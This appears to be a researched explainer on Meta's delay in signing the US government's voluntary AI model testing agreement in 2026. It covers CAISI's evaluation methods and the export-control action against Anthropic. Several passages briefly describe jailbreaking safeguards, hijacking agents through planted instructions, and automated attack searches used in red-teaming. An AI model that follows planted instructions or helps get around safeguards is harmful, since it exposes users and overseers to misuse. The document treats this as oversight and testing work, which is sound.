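# Why Meta held out from the US federal AI model review agreement in 2026

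## What was the federal review that Meta had not joined?

In June 2026 The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta was the only major US AI developer without an agreement to let the federal government test its new models before release. According to Quartz, which relayed the story, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft already had agreements. Meta told the Times that it hoped to sign soon, and it never publicly refused.

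The agreement is a voluntary contract between a single developer and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models, mainly for dangers to national security. It is easy to confuse with a separate federal review scheme that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, and news reports about Meta often mention the two together. They differ in who runs them, which risks they cover and what a developer hands over, and only CAISI's agreement was ready to sign in June 2026.

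### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration set it up after a 2023 executive order on AI and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced the institute's first agreements with developers, which were separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. The two sides would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are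 not legally binding. The government therefore presumably could not have sued either company for failing to send a model.

The Trump administration kept the office but gave it a new brief and renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, Lutnick complained that national security had become a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to continue the testing, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also made it the industry's main contact in the government for testing.

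The next agreements came on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST added that CAISI and its earlier partners had renegotiated their terms to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI policy program of July 2025. The announcement did not name those partners, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Five companies therefore had current agreements in early May.

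It is hard to tell from outside what changed in the renegotiation. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the administration did not disclose the details of the May agreements. The announcements differ in emphasis, though. In 2024 NIST wrote mostly about safety risks and ways to reduce them. In 2026 it wrote about national security, the state of international competition in AI, and testing in classified settings. Some of that may be a change in wording more than in practice, since the institute was already organizing national security tests with other agencies in late 2024.

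The most specific public account of the terms is a slide in a briefing NIST (2026) prepared for 27 March. According to the slide, the memoranda provide privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service so that testers may attack the model. The slide predates the May announcement by more than five weeks, so it may describe the original memoranda, the renegotiated ones or a mixture.

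The slide also counts "3 MOUs with Frontier labs" without naming the labs, although NIST had announced only two at the time. One of the three companies from the May announcement may have signed early, or whoever made the slide may have counted loosely. Public announcements are therefore an imperfect guide to who had signed on a given date. This hardly matters for Meta, because the company confirmed in June that it had not yet signed.

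### How a review works

Each agreement centers on pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model's abilities and weaknesses before its release. Some models are released as open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run and alter them on their own machines. Others are closed, and outsiders can use them only through the developer's products or paid access.

A review starts when the developer gives CAISI access to a model that the public does not yet have, often in a different version from the one that will be released. NIST said in May 2026 that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". Safeguards are the training and filters that make a commercial model refuse dangerous requests. NIST's stated reason for removing them is thoroughness, presumably because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. If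 an evaluator tests whether the finished product could help an amateur produce a nerve agent and it refuses, the evaluator learns that the safeguard held against that wording, but not how good the answer would have been. Users regularly find phrasings that get around safeguards (a practice called jailbreaking), and someone who stole the model could try to strip them out. To judge the danger in those cases, the evaluator has to see what the model can do without safeguards.

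To test the safeguards themselves, an evaluator needs the guarded version of the model and permission to attack it. The waiver in the March briefing is there because developers' terms of service normally forbid such attacks. Some evaluators get even deeper access. For tests that the British and American offices ran in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart. This is probably the most sensitive part of the arrangement for a developer, because few leaks would worry a company more than an unguarded copy of an unreleased model together with a description of its defenses.

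Then come the tests. The national security evaluations look for dual-use abilities, meaning skills that serve legitimate and harmful ends alike, in three fields:

- cyber, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
- biological, such as giving useful help with a dangerous pathogen
- chemical, such as giving useful help with a chemical weapon

NIST's briefing also describes automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It also covers work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail and a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. To study this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. Another CAISI system uses an evolutionary method to search for attacks, generating attempts, keeping those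 that work best and varying them. CAISI measures how much searching it takes to break a given model. This is a harder test than a fixed list of known attacks, which tends to make a model's defenses look stronger than they are because real attackers adapt.

CAISI shares some of this work with other agencies through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the National Institutes of Health; the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the Department of Energy, with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop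 test methods together, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. The taskforce's remit extends beyond CAISI's usual three fields to nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

DeepLearning.AI's article described TRAINS as the body that would evaluate the models. NIST says only that evaluators from across the government "may participate" and that they give feedback through the taskforce. Under either description, a company that signs with CAISI is dealing with more than a standards office, because one of the taskforce's goals, according to the March briefing, is to pass findings to the parts of the government that work on national security.

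Some of the testing can take place in classified settings. This is compatible with Lutnick's 2025 statement, which had CAISI leading *unclassified* evaluations, if the security agencies lead the classified ones. NIST has not explained in detail why some testing would be classified, but a likely reason is that a realistic test of weapons knowledge needs secret questions and answer keys. A developer's engineers would then often lack the clearance to see exactly what their model got right.

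In return, the developer receives the results in confidence, along with advice on fixing the problems testers found. Some evidence suggests that this is useful. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) cited blog posts in which both companies described security improvements they had made after CAISI's tests, and CyberScoop reported that the work had uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. These accounts come from partners with a reason to speak well of each other, though a company seldom publicizes flaws in its own product just to please a partner.

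NIST's two announcements and its briefing include no pass mark, no minimum testing period and no power for CAISI to delay a release. On the public evidence, a developer could receive an alarming result and release the model the next day. The unpublished text may contain further terms.

### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it deals with cyber defense, including hardening federal computer systems, hiring specialists, and forming a clearinghouse where the government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 3, the part that concerns AI developers, gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test and design a voluntary framework around it (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

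The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies had to set a threshold, and a model that reaches it can become a "covered frontier model". Cyber ability is the only criterion in the text, so a model with unremarkable hacking skills would not qualify even if it could give dangerous help with a pathogen, though such a model would obviously interest CAISI.

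The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for building the process. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that CISA could do its part, since the administration had removed a third of its workforce and almost every senior career official. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model counts, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, pointed out that this decision went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

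Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government then jointly choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

The order does not define a trusted partner, but the stated purpose of early access, to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", gives a fair idea of who would qualify. Section 2 has a related provision on getting covered models, where appropriate, to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A model that is very good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so the 30 days serve partly to give defenders time to patch first. Section 3 does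 not specify what the government should do with its access in that time, and the only assessment it describes is the benchmarking.

Under the order, the government gets access to models up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, so it gets the model first, the chosen partners next, and the public last. Quartz correctly put the window ahead of release to trusted partners. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) puts it before developers release their models "more broadly", which most readers will take to mean to the public.

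Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could give the government a week and stay within the terms. The order doesn't set a length for the stage in which only the partners have the model, so the wait before a public launch could exceed 30 days. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another month would release the model publicly after about two months. The order doesn't make clear how the terms apply to a company that wants to release straight to the public.

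The length of the window was disputed before the signing. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the rest of the order was substantially the same as before. He added that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

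Section 3 ends with a clause that addresses that fear. It says no agency may read the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from the day of the signing, highlighted the clause. The clause limits only how agencies may use section 3. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and Trump or a later president could still write a different order. As of June 2026, no developer had to submit a model under the order, and none needed permission to release one.

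### How the agreement relates to the order

The order does not mention CAISI. The closest it comes is requiring the lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials. Four weeks earlier, NIST had repeated that CAISI was the industry's main point of contact for testing. The NSA now had the final say on the most capable models, at least where hacking is concerned.

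| | Testing agreement with CAISI | Review under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Memorandum between one developer and CAISI | Framework open to developers in general |
| In place since | August 2024 for the earliest signatories | Due by 1 August 2026 |
| In charge | CAISI, with other agencies through TRAINS | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director designates models |
| Risks | Cyber, biological and chemical, among others | Cyber |
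| Models | Major new models, in the 2024 wording | Covered frontier models only |
| Timing | Before and after release; no published number of days | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Compulsory | No | No |

As the order is written, an agreement with CAISI neither enters a company into the new framework nor is required for joining it. OpenAI could keep sending models to CAISI and decline to offer one under the order, and Meta could offer a model under the order without signing with CAISI. In practice, the same people would often be involved. The NSA and CISA both sit on the TRAINS taskforce, and it would be odd for them to test a model's hacking skills twice from scratch.

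The government was still settling how to divide the review work while it was pressing Meta to sign. The Wall Street Journal reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the story, described a fight inside the White House over who gets to review the most powerful models and how much the public gets to see. A letter of 30 June from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised the same reports with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It discussed the reported pause alongside the order's classified benchmarking.

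The halt seems to have been partial, because NIST's list of the office's news includes items on two Chinese models released in June and August 2026. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and his predecessor had lasted only days. By November the office had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The office had changed its name again, to fit Trump's preferred term for AI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its listed duties still include voluntary agreements with developers, and are almost word for word those of June 2025, with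 "SI" in place of "AI".

When The New York Times reported on Meta in June, the agencies were still within their 60 days and the framework under the order did not yet exist. The White House finished the document in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AI companies signed the accord at the White House on 29 September. No company could have joined the order's review in June, so Meta cannot have been alone in staying out of it. Meta differed from the other five companies in not having the agreement with CAISI.

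## What was reported about Meta in June 2026, and what did Meta say?

Almost everything the public learned in June about Meta and the testing agreement goes back to one New York Times article of 23 June 2026. Mickle, Tan and Frenkel reported in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its AI models for voluntary review, and had made the request by email. They cited four people familiar with the confidential request, who spoke anonymously because they lacked permission to discuss it.

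### What the unnamed sources said

The same people said that Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement to share its models, a claim that most later headlines repeated. They also said that Meta's policy team had been negotiating with the Commerce Department about "how to proceed". The reporters added that it was unclear whether the two sides would reach an agreement.

Four sources are a decent number for a story like this, but they may not be independent, since all of them could have read the same emails. The article doesn't indicate whether they worked for the government, Meta or someone else. It also doesn't quote the emails, so readers can't tell who sent them, how many there were or whether any included a deadline. "Pressing" could mean several stern messages from a senior official or a couple of polite reminders from CAISI's staff.

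Mickle and colleagues also cited two government officials, who may or may not be among the four. They said companies had been submitting models for several months as a goodwill gesture, so that intelligence and defense officials could check them for national security risks. That timing is a little odd, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the office early access since 2024, while Google, Microsoft and xAI had publicly joined them only seven weeks before the article. The officials may have been speaking loosely, or some companies may have shared models before they signed anything. In the second case, Meta could have done so too, and the lack of a signature would not prove that CAISI had never seen a Meta model.

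### What Meta and the Commerce Department confirmed

Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan told the Times on the record the same day that the company shared the administration's goal of US leadership in "robust and secure frontier AI". Brennan said Meta was still "working through the details" but hoped "to sign the agreement soon". Meta's position is the best-supported part of the story because the company also emailed the same statement to Reuters, whose *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) relied on the Times for its account of the request.

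Brennan confirmed that Meta had not signed by 23 June and that it publicly favored signing. The phrase "the agreement", rather than "an agreement", suggests that the two sides were discussing a particular document, though one word is weak evidence. Brennan did not say which details were unsettled, which side had raised them or what "soon" meant, and did not mention the emails or any pressure. The statement was consistent with Meta planning either to sign within days or to stall until the autumn.

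Commerce Department spokesperson Ben Kass told the Times that CAISI regularly engaged with companies about voluntary agreements. "This story is not unusual," Kass said. "It is the very work CAISI is supposed to be doing." His statement comes close to acknowledging talks with Meta, but he did not confirm the emails or that Meta was the only company missing.

Kass described routine outreach, while the unnamed sources described pressure. Both accounts could be accurate, because an office responsible for collecting voluntary agreements will sometimes press companies that haven't signed. The department also had a reason to downplay the matter, since a voluntary program looks less voluntary when officials pressure a company to join. It did not immediately respond to Reuters, so Kass's remarks to the Times are the only official comment in that day's coverage.

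### What later accounts added

Other outlets retold the story within a day, but they drew on the same article, so the retellings did not independently confirm it. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) noted that the account rested on the Times's reporting and that Meta had not publicly confirmed the substance of the emails.

Some outlets changed the story as they passed it on. Kuo (2026), *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, an article for the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES, credits the Times for the news. Its attached summary describes Meta's policy team as "locked in tense negotiations" with the Commerce Department. The word "tense" does not appear in the Times report as reprinted by the San Juan Daily Star. Newspapers sometimes trim or update such stories, but Reuters, Quartz and The Next Web also worked from the Times and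 don't use the word. The talks may well have been tense, but the unnamed sources described only a negotiation with an uncertain outcome, and the DIGITIMES summary gives no other source for the word.

Guavy, a news feed that attaches sentiment scores to its stories, made a more serious error in the opposite direction. Its item *Meta Backs US AI Leadership Push, Agrees to Model Reviews* reported that Meta had announced on 23 June that it had agreed to let federal agencies review its most advanced models before launch. Meta had announced no such agreement. The date matches Brennan's statement, so Guavy probably mistook a hope of signing for a decision to sign. More careful outlets had already slightly overstated Meta's position. Quartz and The Next Web both wrote that Meta "expects" to reach or sign an agreement, which is a stronger claim than that it hopes to, although they also quoted or reported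 that it had not yet done so.

Smaller changes appear in the summary by Kuo, in Hale (2026), in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, an article for TechRadar, and in a report by Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper:

| Later version | Outlet | Original report or public record |
|---|---|---|
| The "White House calls on Meta" to submit its models | Hale | The request came from "the Trump administration", and Meta was negotiating with the Commerce Department |
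| Meta's rivals had "quietly complied" | Kuo | NIST had announced its agreements with all five in public |
| The other five "have already submitted their latest models" | Herald Business | The five had agreed to submit models |
| Companies "must allow" the government up to 30 days with a new model | Herald Business | The June order "asked" companies for this, and taking part is voluntary |
| Kass: "This is standard practice" | Herald Business | Kass: "This story is not unusual" |

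The quotation probably changed because it was translated into Korean and back. The switch from the Commerce Department to the White House is more misleading, because it suggests that Meta was resisting the review in Trump's June order. Meta's rivals had signed with CAISI, but The Next Web encouraged the same reading by presenting the order as the source of the framework they had joined.

In the original article, Mickle and colleagues wrongly put the order's 30-day window before release to the public. The window comes before release to trusted partners, as Reuters reported.

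### Was Meta the last major holdout?

The Next Web called Meta "the last holdout" in its headline, but the Times report as reprinted doesn't use the word "holdout". The Times cited unnamed sources for its claim that Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement. Meta confirmed that it had not signed, and the five companies that the article lists as having agreed are the five that NIST had named in its announcements. The doubtful part of the claim is "major", which the article doesn't define.

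On 5 May, seven weeks before the Times report, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that "every major U.S. frontier AI lab" now took part in the government's testing. It counted five such labs and did not include Meta. In June, the Times report treated Meta as the only major developer missing, though no company is known to have joined or left the testing between the two reports.

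The claim in May seems to have been Tom's Hardware's own. It credited Bloomberg for the news, but Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), apparently a reprint of the Bloomberg story, names the five companies without saying that they are all the major ones. NIST had written only of agreements with "leading U.S. AI labs", which is easy to misread as meaning all of them. Axios covered the announcement the same day without mentioning Meta. Tom's Hardware did not explain why it left Meta out. It may have assumed that a list of leading labs was complete, or not considered Meta a frontier developer because the first Muse model was only weeks old.

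Meta had a good case for inclusion by June, based on the quality of its models. Mickle and colleagues wrote that Muse Spark, which Meta released in April, nearly matched the performance of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If "major" means a US company whose best model competes with the leaders, the June count is reasonable and the May count was wrong.

It is less clear whether the June count used that standard. It included Microsoft, which is better known for selling access to OpenAI's models than for its own. If Microsoft belongs on the list, Amazon might too, since it trains a family of models called Nova. Nvidia publishes open-weight models under the name Nemotron, and Apple trains models for its own devices. NIST's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026 name none of these three companies. They may have had unannounced agreements, a possibility suggested by NIST's puzzling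 count of three memoranda in March. If they had none, Meta was not the only large American company training AI models without an agreement, and the claim holds only because the people counting did not consider the others major developers.

The government's other AI programs involved different companies, so who counted as a major developer evidently depended on the program. In early May, The Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written news, relayed an Al Jazeera report that the Defense Department had made deals with seven companies to use AI on its classified networks. They were Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and a startup called Reflection. Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection are absent from the Times's list of five. That list could still be right, because a supplier of computing or chips can be useful to the military without having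 a leading model of its own. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists both Nvidia and Meta among the companies taking part in the review framework that the White House finished in August.

Calling Meta a "holdout" also normally implies that it resisted terms others had accepted. Nobody in the June reporting, named or unnamed, said that Meta had refused to sign. The best evidence of resistance is that officials felt they had to press the company and that the Times thought the talks might fail. Both facts suggest that more remained to be done than signing a finished document. They don't show which side was delaying the agreement or why Meta hadn't signed.

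The other companies' dates make Meta's position look less unusual. On the public record, Google, Microsoft and xAI reached their agreements more than 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was seven weeks behind those three when the Times published its article, which is not a long time to negotiate terms that could give government testers an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. However, no public account gives the date Meta's talks began. The Next Web's article was more cautious than its headline, writing of Meta's reluctance, "if that is what it is", and ending by describing Meta as the one major developer "that has not yet said yes".

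## Why did the government press Meta, and what could it do if Meta refused?

No official publicly explained why the government wanted to test Meta's models in particular. It sought early access to new models in general because they had become very good at hacking. No law required Meta to sign a testing agreement, and none of the June reporting mentions a threat to punish the company if it declined. But the Commerce Department, which was negotiating with Meta, had just shown that it would take strong action against an AI developer. Eleven days before the Times story, it had used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline.

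### Why officials wanted early access

The administration had spent its first year removing restrictions on AI. Even the June order says American leadership comes partly from a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Axios described the May testing agreements as a sharp change from that approach.

The change came after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April. The company said Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Federal agencies scrambled to get access, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal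 Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about what Mythos could do to banks. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

Much of the government therefore learned of a threat to its own computer systems from a company's announcement. CAISI may have known sooner, because it had an agreement with Anthropic. It had no agreement with Meta, whose next model might be just as good at hacking.

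Officials described in broad terms what they hoped to learn. NIST wrote in May that the agreements would give the government "a clear understanding" of what AI could do and would lead developers to improve their products voluntarily. Reuters, in its story on Meta, said the aim was to spot threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before developers deploy their tools widely. Neither account suggests that officials had found a particular danger in Muse Spark.

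Administration officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in May that new models should be released only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so Hassett was describing something close to licensing. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, quickly played the remark down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June was voluntary, and CSIS concluded that worries about Mythos had barely changed the administration's overall approach. Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a much more drastic step than anything in the order.

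### How Commerce took Anthropic's models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. The US government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). One unnamed person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Dawn's reprint of the Reuters story.

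Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the administration. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, in which a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws.

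At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Citizens and lawful permanent residents could still use them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

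Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), though Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

Lawyers call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at Commerce, uses such letters to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. According to S&P Global (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that it also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Commerce had used the letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations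 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's note, sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
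- A section of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's requirement applied to people from Canada as much as to people from China.

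The factual case was also disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check the claim fairly easily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which also wanted Meta's signature, as the part of Commerce that assesses models.

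Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list of approved organizations included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

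Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic had been sharing models with the government since 2024, and by the end of the dispute it had promised expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with the tests.

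### Could Commerce do the same to Meta?

Like Fable 5, Muse Spark is a closed model whose developer serves people in many countries, so Commerce's reasoning, if it holds for Fable 5, could also hold for Muse Spark. Mayer Brown warned that the precedent might reach far beyond one or two developers. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had sent similar letters to other developers or planned to (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no such plans, even for models with comparable hacking abilities.

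The legal weakness is that using a closed model may not be an export, because the model stays on the company's servers and the user receives only its answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside its controls, provided no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power. BIS issued a rule on remote access in November, but according to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule concerns advanced chips and servers. The announcement does not mention access to models.

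Commerce's best reply is probably that access starts to look like a transfer of the technology if a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is unconvincing. Engineers can also, with difficulty, work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

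To control a Meta model, Commerce would also need a factual basis for arguing that the model was essential to national security or likely to help foreign military intelligence. Declining to sign a voluntary agreement is not a ground for control under either provision that Lutnick used. Nobody has reported that the department reached either conclusion about Muse Spark.

These objections might not help Meta much. Anthropic disagreed with the letter and complied the same day. A customer with employees in Canada filed the lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes, and it was only a week old when Lutnick withdrew the controls. A legally doubtful order can still take a model offline for weeks if the company would rather negotiate than risk prosecution. Meta could probably have held out longer than Anthropic because it makes most of its money from advertising. Anthropic's business is selling access to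 its models, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Rozenshtein considers model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself and anyone who has them can run the model. But Commerce can't recall copies that people around the world have already downloaded. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives this as the reason open-weight models had so far escaped export restrictions. The regulations also exempt software that is already in wide circulation, and a model that anyone can download has a much better claim to that exemption than Fable 5 did.

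To control an open-weight model, Commerce would have to act before Meta published it. A letter covering unreleased weights could require Meta to get a license before posting them online, although Meta might argue that the exemption protects publication. Such a letter could also keep Meta's foreign researchers from working on their own model, as the June letter briefly did at Anthropic. Commerce would find it harder to know in time that the model was dangerous. A testing agreement would help with that, which may be one reason officials wanted Meta, with its history of releasing weights, to sign, though no official has said so.

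### Contracts and informal requests

The government can also stop buying from a company. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the Pentagon had never before applied that label to a US company. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

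This kind of pressure looks weaker against Meta. The company was not among the seven reported in May to have deals to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified networks, and federal sales can't be more than a small part of its revenue. A ban would have lost it future business and caused some embarrassment.

Officials can get a lot just by asking. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Mayer Brown describes a developer, evidently OpenAI, that agreed to this as a "short-term step" toward a wider release. OpenAI went along even though, Axios reported, it considered the government's reviews unsustainable. The release came two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, which OpenAI almost certainly knew about.

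When Trump signed the June order, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients of a milder kind of pressure. It said voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard once most of an industry joins, and companies that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. Meta was already in that position with CAISI's agreement. It was the only name missing from a list of six, which was awkward publicity whatever the reason for the delay.

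The June accounts of Meta describe emails, a request and negotiations, but none reports that an official threatened Meta with export controls, lost contracts or any other penalty. The closest thing to a warning came in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. He was talking about developers in general and the order's review, which is separate from CAISI's agreement.

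### Was the review voluntary in practice?

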